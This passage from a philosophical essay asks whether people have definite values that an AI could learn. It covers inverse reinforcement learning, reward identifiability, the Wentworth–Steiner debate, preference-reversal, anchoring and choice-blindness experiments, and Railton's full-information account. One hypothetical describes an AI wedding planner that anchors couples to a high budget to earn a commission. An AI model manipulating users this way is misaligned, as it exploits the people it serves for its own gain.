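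A policy π specifies what the person does in every situation. A planner *p* turns a reward function *R* into a policy, and the pair fits the person if *p*(*R*) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the machine already has the person's whole policy, including what they would do in situations that never arise, so observing them for longer can't help.

Suppose a man on a diet walks past the cakes in the supermarket, eats a slice at an office party, and goes jogging the next morning. His behaviour is consistent with at least five interpretations of what he values.

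| Reading | What he wants | How he turns wants into actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak-willed | To be slim and, less strongly, to eat cake | Sensibly, unless cake is within reach |
| Fully rational | To do exactly what he does in each situation | He always picks what he wants most |
| Perfectly anti-rational | To do anything except what he does | He always picks what he wants least |
| Indifferent | Nothing | By fixed habits that ignore his wants |
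| Reversed | To be fat and, less strongly, to avoid cake | He reverses his wants, then acts like the weak-willed dieter |

All five predict the same behaviour, down to the last crumb. The fully rational reading gives a score of 1 to each action he takes and 0 to every alternative. The anti-rational reading changes the sign of every score and has him pick the lowest. The same trick works on any reading. If −*p* is the planner that reverses every score and then does what *p* would do,

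(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π,

so every sensible account of a person has a twin with the opposite wants. In fact *any* reward function fits, because there is always a planner that ignores wants and produces the observed behaviour anyway. The dieter might secretly long for nothing but canaries.

Ties of this kind do little harm in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the result, compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes identical predictions, and notes that people could use either. But a machine built to help the dieter has to choose what to do with his fridge. Suppose it can fill the fridge with cake or clear the cake out, and that the right choice is worth +1 to him and the wrong one −1. A wrong guess leaves him 2 worse off than a right one, and a coin toss leaves him 1 worse off on average, whatever he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite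 a general theorem that, whatever a machine does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The indifferent, fully rational and anti-rational readings each need only the behaviour and a few extra symbols, so they are about as simple as a reading can be.

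Suppose that the dieter's behaviour takes a million bits to describe and the indifferent reading adds 100. The weak-willed reading might add 20,000, because it may also have to record which of his actions are mistakes and how serious each one is. If each extra bit halves a reading's prior probability, the weak-willed reading is 2^−19,900 times as likely as the indifferent one. The weak-willed reading's reversed twin differs from it only by a couple of minus signs.

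Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd readings are close to the minimum complexity and that the twins are about equally complex, as long as the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. This condition matters because someone could invent a language in which the sensible reading is a single symbol. They also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible reading is more complex than the odd ones, partly because human biases are very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and a full account of the bias would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

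Even if describing a man as a weak-willed dieter is the shortest way to generate his behaviour, the odd readings could be built from that description and would be just as simple. Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the indifferent reading. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would rule it out, but wouldn't rule out a mixture that treats the dieter as indifferent on weekdays and fully rational at weekends.

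### When the planner is known

An observer who knows exactly how someone turns wants into actions may still be unable to tell from those actions what the person wants. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward function that gives the same score everywhere makes all behaviour optimal. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) notes that three standard models of behaviour, two of which allow for some randomness, each leave a whole set of possible reward functions.

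*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes this set for agents who usually, but not always, choose better actions. Let Φ assign any number to each situation, and let β be the weight that the person gives to the next step compared with the present one. Then the reward functions *r* and

*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + Φ(*s*) − β*E*[Φ(*s*′)]

produce identical behaviour, where *s* is the situation, *a* the action and *s*′ the situation that follows. No amount of data from the same environment can distinguish them.

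For example, a student can go out for the evening, which is worth 5 to her, or stay in and revise. Revising is worth nothing in itself, but it leaves her prepared the next day, which is worth 10. If β is 0.9, revising is worth 9 and she will usually stay in. Now let Φ be −10 for being prepared and 0 otherwise. The new reward function gives her 9 for the revising itself and nothing for being prepared, so the comparison is still 9 to 5. Her behaviour is the same whether she wants to be prepared or loves revising. But a pill that prepared her without any work would be valuable to her only if she wants to be prepared.

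An observer who could offer the student the pill might find out whether she wants to be prepared or loves revising. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that, for agents like this, observing the same wants in sufficiently different environments reveals the reward function up to a constant. Observing them at two levels of patience also works. If the student became less patient and β fell to 0.5, revising would still be worth 9 to her if she loved it, but only 5 if she wanted to be prepared, in which case she would be torn. Amin and Singh likewise find that a few environments are enough to remove this kind of ambiguity if the experimenter can choose any environment.

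*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that van der Laan and colleagues found a condition under which an observer can identify the reward function exactly. The observer has to know some way of behaving whose expected reward is zero in every situation. For example, if lying in bed is worth nothing to the student even when she is prepared, then she can't be getting 10 just from being prepared. But an observer who knows this already knows something about what she wants.

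Other kinds of evidence also leave gaps. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out what demonstrations and comparisons between courses of action leave undetermined, even with unlimited data. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to people whose preferences can change as the options get closer, such as a dieter who resolves two weeks ahead to refuse cake and then accepts it.

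A mistaken assumption about the planner causes worse trouble. Suppose the weak-willed dieter eats cake at 80% of parties, and an observer assumes that people choose each option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. The observer will conclude that eating cake is worth

ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39

more to him than refusing it, and will only become surer of this after another ten thousand parties. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes, the reward function inferred in such a case is well defined but need not be the agent's own. Precision is therefore not enough for premise 2, because an exact answer can still be about something other than what the person wants.

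The dieter might also eat the cake because he wrongly believes it is sugar-free. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much an agent's behaviour reveals about its world-model, and what the remaining uncertainty implies about how the agent might act when circumstances change.

### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

Philosophers had come across similar puzzles decades earlier in thinking about language. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist learning an unknown language by watching its speakers, who say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit". By adjusting the translations of other words, the linguist could make either meaning fit everything the speakers would ever say. In Quine's view, even the complete physical facts would not decide between the two translations, so neither was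 uniquely correct.

Donald Davidson stressed that an interpreter has to work out beliefs and meanings together. A man who calls a passing ketch a "yawl" may have misidentified the boat, or he may use the word differently from us. The interpreter faces two unknowns, much like a machine that has to infer both a planner and a reward function. Davidson's solution was a principle of charity, by which interpreters must treat a stranger as mostly right and reasonable, since otherwise they have no grounds for attributing beliefs to him. Charity excludes the perfectly anti-rational dieter, because if a man always did what he supposedly wanted least, we would have no reason to say that he wanted the opposite.

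Davidson accepted that several interpretations might fit the evidence, but compared them to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which record the same temperatures in different numbers. The comparison works for two reward functions that differ by a constant, but not for two that disagree about whether to fill a man's fridge with cake or empty it.

The philosopher David Lewis asked a question very close to premise 1. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), he supposed that we knew every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. He later argued that fitting Karl's behaviour is too weak a requirement, because one could distort his beliefs and desires together so that they still support the same actions. In 1983 he proposed that some meanings are more *eligible* than others because they follow more natural divisions in the world. For example,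 "Karl wants a long life" is a more eligible interpretation than "Karl wants a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants to live for an even number of weeks".

Wentworth's appeal to real patterns is a reply of the same kind. He and Lewis both hold that behaviour and usage don't have to settle the choice between candidates alone, because the world itself favours some of them. Lewis relied on natural properties, while Wentworth relies on patterns that help minds make predictions, so Wentworth can explain more clearly why people would have the favoured concepts.

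Some readings of the dieter do badly by this standard. A complete list of what he would do in every situation is a poor candidate for what he wants, because refusing supermarket cake and eating party cake have little in common except that he does both. "Being slim" is much more eligible. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule out this reply, because they measured the simplicity of the whole account of a person, whereas Lewis was concerned with how natural the contents of the person's beliefs and desires are. But being fat is just as natural as being slim, so eligibility can't exclude the reversed twin, and we need charity for that. Eligibility also doesn't settle whether the slice of cake was a lapse or a treat he was right to enjoy, since both slimness and cake are natural things to want.

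### Looking inside the head

Premise 1 is about a brain as well as behaviour, and brains contain evidence that actions leave out. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker example. Alice holds two kings, and the cards on the table give her a full house that only four tens could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his manner, that he has the tens. These wants are opposites in this situation, but they lead to the same action.

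If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, though we would be trusting that a variable called "Alice's cards" stands for her cards. Neurons don't have labels, so a scientist would first need to work out what their activity represents. That seems possible in principle, and it would remove many odd readings. If the scientist found that the dieter had imagined himself slimmer, felt drawn to the idea and then planned his run, she would have good reason to reject the indifferent reading. Wentworth and Lorell's account of values as compressed reward signals relies on this sort of internal evidence.

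Steiner doubts that internal evidence would be enough. He was the objector who asked in the July 2020 thread whether a log is a tree, and he continued the argument with Wentworth in the comments on *The Pointers Problem*. There he compared models of human values to fractions that approximate pi. The fraction 22/7 is wrong by about 0.0013 and 355/113 by less than 0.0000003, while 3 is the easiest to remember. None is the *true* fraction, and the best one depends on what one needs it for. He thought that describing a person involves vastly more such choices. But the comparison also counts partly against him, because pi itself is an exact number, and closeness to it makes some fractions better than others.

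Wentworth replied with the example of a robot into which he had hard-coded a utility function. The robot's atoms have no goals, and people might attribute different goals to it depending on whether they described its circuits or its code. Yet when he says "the utility function I hard-coded", his meaning seems unambiguous, because his own world-model supplies the right level of description. He added that specifying exactly what the phrase corresponds to in the physical robot would be an instance of the pointers problem.

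This seems a good answer to anyone who thinks that several levels of description are enough to make goals ambiguous. But Wentworth's phrase is precise partly because he wrote the code. Suppose a stranger found the robot and saw that it nearly always picks the highest-scoring action, but picks the second highest when the top one involves stairs. She couldn't tell whether this was a fault or a deliberate part of its goal. Wentworth could tell her, but nobody wrote the dieter's code. Steiner says in *Reducing Goodhart* that people don't have their values written in Fortran inside their skulls. He thinks extracting a person's values always involves choices, such as which atoms belong to the person and what to do when the person says different things at different times.

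One commenter on the series objected that this shows only that a good model of a person's values is hard to find, not that none exists. Steiner's position is stronger. In *Goodhart*, the last post of the series, he considers the possibility that even the exact state of his brain would leave room for different conclusions about what he wants. He doesn't prove that it would, but the dieter's slice of cake shows how it could happen. Two neuroscientists might agree about every urge and resolution in the dieter's brain and still disagree about whether eating the cake was a mistake.

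### Adding assumptions

People do work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to people as well as machines, so the two researchers conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and which actions are reasonable. They stress that nobody can deduce these assumptions from observation alone.

In a research agenda published in 2019, Armstrong tried to use such assumptions. A machine would look for preferences in a person's mental models, as when the dieter pictures himself next summer and judges that it would be better to be slim. It would then combine these partial preferences into a single utility function, partly by using the person's preferences about their own preferences. The method has to assume that when someone imagines an outcome and judges it to be better, this is at least some evidence that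 they want it. Few people would object to that assumption, and it is enough to make the dieter's reversed twin very implausible.

Other assumptions are more controversial. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the assumptions vary like this, machines that learn them from different groups may interpret the dieter differently.

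De Font-Reaulx proposes inferring some of a person's values from others, which adds a different kind of constraint. He argues this can work because values have a "generative rational structure". For example, a man who wants to see his grandchildren grow up has reason to want good health, and so to want exercise and a working hospital.

This makes the fully rational reading of the dieter look even worse, because its list of wants has no such structure. But the reversed twin has a structure too. Someone who wanted never to see his grandchildren would have reason to want poor health, so if we infer values from other values, a mistake about the starting point carries through to the rest. The method also assumes that people are reasonably rational about means and ends, which is in doubt when the dieter eats cake.

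### Doing without a unique answer

In the July 2020 thread, Steiner argued that any search for the right method of learning human values is circular, because nobody knows how to program a computer to check that a method "performs well" without already referring to human values. Suppose one program studies the dieter and empties his fridge, while another fills it. To judge which did better, we would need to know what the dieter wants, which is what the programs were supposed to find out. Steiner suggested two ways out. One was a theory of humans as approximate agents that could be used to judge methods without knowing anyone's values. The other was a theory for learning about people and, at the same time, learning the standards for judging what has been learned.

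Wentworth replied that by "performs well" he meant only that a program learns patterns that exist in the world. This avoids the circle, since we can test whether a pattern exists by making predictions. But the dieter's craving and resolution, like the smoker's, are both real patterns, and it is hard to see how to choose between them without some view of what matters to him.

Steiner responded by giving up the search for a unique answer. His series is about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what people want once somebody optimises it. A school that concentrates on raising its pupils' scores on a 100-question test may end up teaching them only those questions. Alignment researchers often describe the danger by comparing an AI's proxy with a person's true values. Steiner thinks that people have no such true values, and that we can only compare different reasonable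 models of what they want. On his version of the law, optimising hard for one model produces results that are bad by the standards of the others.

In his example, ten models predict how much someone would like a meal. Nine give it 2 out of 10, and the tenth gives it 1,000. The average is

(9 × 2 + 1,000) / 10 = 101.8,

so a machine that averaged the models would choose this meal over one that all ten rated 8. If exactly one model were true and nobody knew which, averaging would be the right approach. Steiner thinks none of them is uniquely true, so the machine should treat the disagreement itself as a warning. He wants AI systems to stay mostly in situations where reasonable models agree, and to learn how people want to be modelled. He accepts that this is self-referential and doesn't mind. An AI would not need to hit the tiny target of someone's true values, only to land in what he calls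 a "fuzzy blob" of values that people could reasonably attribute to them.

This is a sensible aim, but Steiner admits that he has no worked-out method for achieving it. The outcome may also depend on how such an AI is set up, since somebody has to tell it whose values to learn and how to begin modelling them. One commenter pointed out that when machines are inventing new technologies, every option may be unfamiliar, which would make it impossible to stay with familiar situations.

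Wentworth had already conceded that a person's values probably leave some options unranked, and suggested representing them as a set of complete rankings. A machine could then count one outcome as better than another only if it was placed higher in every ranking in the set. If the set included the dieter's reversed twin, no outcome could count as better than any other, because the twin would reverse every preference in another ranking. Without the twin and the other odd readings, the rankings agree about a great deal. In all of them, for example, he would rather not be poisoned, so a machine aimed at poisoning him is on the wrong side of the divide on every reasonable account of his values. But a machine that clears out his fridge and a machine that fills it with cake could each be on the right side according to some rankings and the wrong side according to others.

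## The objection that values are constructed

A man who has never thought about shades of grey has to choose one for his hall. He picks one from a chart and for years afterwards calls it his favourite. He probably had no favourite before he looked at the chart, so his preference is constructed.

All the facts about the dieter fitted several accounts of what he wanted. With a constructed preference, by contrast, asking the question creates a new fact. There may then be exactly one answer, but different wording might have produced another. If values are like this, premise 1 is false before the question is asked, and a machine that asks people what they want partly creates the values it was supposed to find.

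People also call values "constructed" in two senses that weaken premise 1 less. The first is that cultures construct them. A girl in Naples learns her grammar from the people around her, yet there is a fact about which sentences sound right to her. The values she learns from those people could be just as definite. Culture matters more to whether people share values than to whether any one person has them.

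The other is constructivism, the philosophical view that claims about value are true because they follow from the standpoint of someone who already values things, not because they match values that exist independently of everyone. Its defenders include Christine Korsgaard and Sharon Street. The offside rule in football is a human invention, but a striker can be offside even if nobody notices. Likewise, a constructivist can accept that there are facts about what a person values, including facts she has missed. But if the values she starts from change with the wording of each question, what follows from them changes too.

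### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The classic evidence for construction in the moment comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payout. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payouts are

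0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95 and 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94.

In the first experiment, 173 students chose between imaginary bets. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. If choices and prices came from the same preferences, each student should have put the higher price on the bet they had chosen. Instead, 73% priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one. They said their preferences were just as strong in these cases as in the consistent ones, so they had not been indifferent.

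Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people used different methods to choose between bets and to price them. When choosing, they paid most attention to the chances. When setting a price, they started from the amount they could win and didn't reduce it enough. One participant, who had a 7 in 36 chance of winning a bet, explained that he had looked at the chances when choosing but at the points on offer when naming his price.

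Careless mistakes can't explain the results. Suppose that people truly prefer the safer bet with probability *p*, and sometimes give the wrong answer in either task. The pattern of answers then determines *p*(1 − *p*), which can never be more than 0.25. The three experiments in the paper gave values of 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270. The nearest possible case is *p* = 0.5, where mistakes should produce equal numbers of reversals in both directions. In the first experiment, 42.5% of responses were reversals of the expected kind and only 3.1% were reversals in the other direction.

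In the third experiment, 14 students played for real money. They considered each question three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and 11 of them still reversed at least once. The experimenter then tried to persuade these 11 to change their answers, if necessary by showing them how they could lose money. Suppose a man prices the riskier bet at $7 and the safer one at $4, but would rather play the safer one. He should be willing to buy the riskier bet for $7, swap it for the safer one, and sell that for $4. He is then $3 poorer, owns neither bet, and could go through the same trades again. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more after hearing this argument. The other two insisted that their original answers were how they really felt.

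In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) moved their research to a Las Vegas casino, where a professional dealer ran the game for ten weeks and players staked their own money. Forty-four people finished it, including seven dealers. When they had chosen the safer of two favourable bets, they priced the riskier one higher 81% of the time. They made the opposite reversal in only 10% of the cases where it was possible. With bets that lost money on average, they made the expected reversal 76% of the time. This makes it unlikely that they had set high prices merely because they enjoyed playing, since that habit would have reduced the number of reversals with losing bets.

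Preference reversals have replicated well. According to Collins and James (2015), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment with tighter controls in 1979 and still found the effect, and James Cox and Grether reduced it in 1996.

It is less clear that people who reverse have no preference to begin with. Lichtenstein and Slovic themselves suggested that the strain of combining different kinds of information may push people into methods that "do an injustice to" their underlying values, which assumes that they have some. Two scales may likewise disagree about a bag of flour that has a definite weight. We can find out which scale is wrong, but nobody has an independent way to check whether a gambler's choice or his price was the mistake.

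### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports six experiments on how an irrelevant number can affect what people will pay. In the first, 55 business students considered whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered about $16. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a trackball, so they agreed about which was better.

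Ariely and colleagues next used a loud, high-pitched noise, which has no shop price, in case the students had just been guessing what keyboards cost. Participants heard a sample first, so they knew exactly what they were pricing. Some then considered whether they would listen again if paid 10 cents, and others if paid 50 cents. The first group then demanded an average of about 40 cents per noise and the second about 60 cents, and the gap had not closed after nine rounds. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, in roughly the same proportions.

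Ariely and colleagues call this pattern "coherent arbitrariness". They think people often begin with only a vague range of acceptable prices. Something arbitrary determines their first answer, and they then keep later answers consistent with it. In another experiment, participants considered three different sums in turn, and the first influenced their final price more than the last.

This weakens one kind of evidence for premise 1. Consistent choices don't show that someone had priorities before they started choosing. A man's priorities could look like a natural latent behind his choices in spring and autumn merely because he remembered one arbitrary answer and stuck to it.

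The effect had limits. Participants in one experiment also ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. Their social security numbers had affected their prices, but made no detectable difference to the ranking. They may have known how bad the noise was without knowing what that was worth in dollars. But the effect also appeared when no money was involved. In the last experiment, people chose between hearing the noise and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. Those who had first considered one minute of noise would put up with 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, and those who had first considered three minutes would put up with 162. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, went further and argued that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad, even after trying a sample.

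These results have replicated less reliably than preference reversals. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, had 316 people in Amsterdam roll a die twice to produce a price, then asked whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price. Participants with high rolls then asked for €6.07 on average and those with low rolls for €5.79, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ioannidis and colleagues also pooled earlier experiments with real payments and found a clear effect when people might have thought the number was informative, and none when it was plainly random, though few of the studies used plainly random numbers. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, describe the effect as robust for standard factual estimates but inconsistent for preferences. Researchers also disagree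 about what counts as a failed replication. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argued that one reported failure was entirely consistent with the original results.

If Ioannidis and colleagues are right, people take the random number as a hint about what the thing is worth, rather than simply absorbing it. This is somewhat less damaging to premise 1, especially for goods with a market price. But someone who needs a hint about how much he minds a noise he has just heard can't have had a very definite price in mind.

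### Defending answers they never gave

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues studied whether people notice when someone secretly replaces their choice. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes their first experiment. Participants chose the more attractive of two women from their photographs, then explained their choice with the photograph in hand. In 3 of the 15 rounds, a card trick left them holding the photograph they had rejected. They missed 87% of these swaps at the time, and some explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had.

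Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a similar trick on moral opinions. Participants filled in a paper survey about moral principles and current controversies, and the form then secretly reversed two of their answers. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and they often argued coherently for the opposite of the view they had just stated.

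Other researchers have reproduced this "choice blindness" many times, and Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, say that it has appeared in a variety of domains. The size of the effect varies considerably: participants detected about 40% of 264 altered ratings in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, and corrected 61% of altered answers in *Self-delivered misinformation*. The effect looks larger when measured by how many people missed at least one change, which was 72% of participants in the latter study.

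People who don't notice that their answer was altered may still have had an opinion, since they reasonably trust that a form contains what they wrote on it. In an Argentine experiment, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, participants detected only 40% of the altered answers they were asked to justify, and those who noticed something wrong assumed it was their own mistake. But no one who had said they would vote for one of the presidential candidates had changed their mind by the end. They seem to have known which side they were on better than they knew their answers to particular questions.

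The stronger evidence for construction comes from what people prefer after a swap. Taya and colleagues note that people can come to like an option more because they believe they chose it, in which case the swap has helped to create a preference. People can also explain a choice they never made as fluently as one they did make, so their explanations are less useful as evidence about their values.

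### Whether practice reveals what people want

Plott accepted that people's first answers are often erratic, but he proposed in the 1990s that they have stable preferences and discover them through practice. A woman may order badly on her first visit to a restaurant and well on her tenth, though her tastes haven't changed. On this view, the laboratory studies mostly tested people who had little practice with the choices they faced.

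Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) tested whether repeated trading makes such inconsistencies disappear. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. This gap shrank with repetition, as Plott's view would suggest, but preference reversals did not. They concluded that there is reason to doubt that repeated markets generally reveal consistent preferences.

Even where trading makes people's prices more alike, they may not be discovering their own preferences. After pricing the wine, the participants in Amsterdam traded it with one another, and the average gap between a person's price and their group's average fell from €2.06 to €1.64. They might have been learning what the wine cost in shops, or copying each other. When Ariely and colleagues ran auctions for their unpleasant noise, bids became more similar within each group, but groups that had started from 10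 cents and from a dollar stayed far apart. Plott would have better evidence if people who started with different prices ended up with the same one.

His view works best where people can try things repeatedly and learn from the results. Most people get little practice at deciding whether to have children or how to care for a dying parent. If preferences become definite only through practice, the most important ones may never do so.

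### Broad priorities and particular trade-offs

Broad values look steadier than prices. In 2001 the psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi reported that people in dozens of countries put general values in a similar order, with kindness to those close to them near the top and power over others near the bottom. Studies that follow the same people for several years tend to find that their priorities change slowly. Both findings would be hard to explain if people made up all their values on the spot.

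Two things limit what these surveys can establish. Researchers usually repeat much the same questionnaire, which can by itself produce consistent answers. If Lichtenstein and Slovic had asked only for prices, they would have found a consistent preference for risky bets. Also, two countries can have similar averages even when neighbours within each country disagree greatly.

Even if the priorities are real, they leave many decisions open. In the experiment with the vinegar drink, everyone presumably preferred less noise and a smaller drink. If a machine had to choose for them between the drink and two minutes of noise, then going by the averages, it should give the drink to the people who had first considered one minute of noise, and the noise to those who had first considered three. Knowing that people dislike both wouldn't help it choose. A machine that ran a city's budget would have to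 make many similar decisions, such as how many minutes of ambulance delay a new library is worth.

Another argument for a common core comes from evolution. Nearly all humans fear death, love their children and like to be warm, probably because of shared adaptations. We could define "human values" as whatever these adaptations fix, and leave the term undefined where people differ. The definition could even cover some of the differences. If people who grow up in danger reliably care more about group loyalty and less about individual freedom, everyone may share a rule that makes loyalty matter more in dangerous times.

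But shared ancestry doesn't make people uniform, as blood groups show. Evolution may have given us hostility towards outsiders as well as kindness to our families. Anyone who keeps the kindness and leaves out the hostility is relying on something besides biology. At best, the argument supports a minimum set of shared values. That would be enough to put a machine that starved people on the wrong side of Wentworth's divide, but not to determine how a machine should weigh the library against the ambulances.

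### Aiming at something other than fixed values

Some writers conclude that AI systems should not aim at a fixed set of values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons. They propose that the people an AI affects should negotiate standards suited to its social role, and that the AI should meet those standards instead. For example, a good accountant keeps honest books without first working out what her client wants from life.

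This view still allows a divide between systems that follow the standards of their role and systems that only appear to while pursuing something else. But those standards would come from an agreement between people, not from facts about anyone's brain, and they would change whenever people renegotiated them.

The philosopher Ruth Chang gives a different reason to think that some values do not exist in advance. Suppose a woman can't decide between careers as a lawyer and as a musician. If the two were equally good for her, an extra £500 a year as a lawyer should settle it, but it doesn't. Chang concludes that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal, a relation she calls being "on a par". In *Hard Choices* (2017) and other work, she argues that a person in this position can *commit* to one option, and that the commitment itself gives her a new reason.

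This suggests a divide between systems that leave such commitments to people and systems that make them on people's behalf. If a machine predicted with 95% confidence that the woman would choose music and enrolled her in a conservatoire, it would probably get the career right, but she would not have made the commitment that gave her the extra reason. A defender of premise 1 could reply that she was only discovering a leaning she already had. It is hard to think of an experiment that would distinguish the two accounts.

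The third proposal starts from how researchers use the word "values". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) examines 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most of them did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this risks reducing complex, culturally dependent ideas to a choice between two options. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar complaint about the word "alignment", comparing it to political slogans that different groups fill with their own meanings. In some projects, the people rating an AI's answers decide what "harmful" means, while in others the company gives them detailed definitions.

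The gambling experiments suggest that the form of the question could matter here too. People who compare two answers might rank them differently from people who score each one separately, and a model would then learn different "values" from each group.

Ahmed and colleagues' criticism counts against Wentworth's claim that people already mean something precise by "human values", at least where researchers use the phrase. But they worry that replacing human raters with AI judges and synthetic data could remove ways for people to contest a model's values. This suggests another possible divide, based on whether people can still contest a system's values.

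*What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (Klingefjord, 2024) describes a way to track values while people are still forming them. It treats a value as what a person pays attention to when making a choice. For one person, honesty may mean noticing whether a listener could take her words too strongly, and for another it may mean checking his methods. People then say which values they think are wiser in which situations, and their answers form a "moral graph" that can guide a model. Klingefjord wants the graph to capture what people learn as their values change, which an average of their current opinions would miss.

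These proposals all give weight to *how* people arrive at their values. Suppose two couples with similar tastes and savings each use an AI system to plan a wedding, and neither has a budget in mind. The first system opens by suggesting £30,000, because it earns a commission and has learned that couples stay close to the first figure they hear. The second asks about the couple's guests and savings. The first couple spends £28,000 and the second £12,000, and both are happy with the result. The two systems did equally well if we judge them by what the couples wanted in the end. They differ because the first chose its opening suggestion to make the couple want a more expensive wedding.

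This may be a difference of kind, since it concerns the system's aim. But no way of opening the conversation is completely neutral, and the second system's questions about savings probably lowered the budget. Friends also change our minds, often by arguing with us, and few people would want a machine that never changed theirs. A divide based on aims therefore needs a standard for which influences are acceptable. If people's views about that standard also depend on how they are asked, the objection applies to it too, unless those views would settle on reflection.

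## Whether reflection settles what a person values

People often find that they were wrong about what they wanted, and Wentworth used this to answer his critics. In the July 2020 thread, he said that if a person's idea of their values fits several patterns in the world, an AI should point at the one they are revising towards as they learn. Another objection was that an AI should follow a person's own idea of their values, not an improved version. He again replied that people improve that idea themselves.

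Appealing to reflection could also answer the objection that values are underspecified or constructed. The dieter's behaviour fits several accounts of what he wants, but with enough thought he might settle on one of them. A gambler may price a bet differently depending on how he is asked, but might still arrive at the same price after long reflection. Wentworth added the condition that the process by which people form concepts works correctly and continues to do so.

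It is hard to know whether values meet this condition. Wentworth's reply works only if reflecting on one's values is more like remembering a tune than composing one. The two may feel alike, since both can involve humming a version and changing the notes that sound wrong. But a person remembering a tune is revising towards one that already exists, so he should arrive at the same tune each time he tries, while a composer might have written a different tune on another day.

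### Advisers who know everything

Philosophers had long tried to define a person's good by what that person would want under better conditions. In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick considered defining it as what someone would desire now if they foresaw and vividly imagined the consequences of every course open to them. Peter Railton gave a more careful version in "Moral Realism" (1986). He starts with an actual person, A, and imagines A+, who is A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of himself and his circumstances. In the passage that *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes, Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position, rather than what A+ wants for himself.

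This matters because A+ has no use for some of the things that A needs. A lost hiker's fully informed self already knows the way, so he doesn't want a map, but he would want the hiker to look for one. In Railton's own example, a homesick traveller called Lonnie craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. The informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

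Railton calls this "objectified subjective interest", according to *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Metapsychology's review of his essays. It depends on Lonnie's own psychology, yet he can be wrong about it. In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) says Railton holds that natural facts independent of anyone's opinion determine what is good for a person. Premise 1 requires a fact of roughly this sort, though Zhuang argues against Railton's account. Railton was writing only about what is good *for* someone, whereas people value many things that do them no good.

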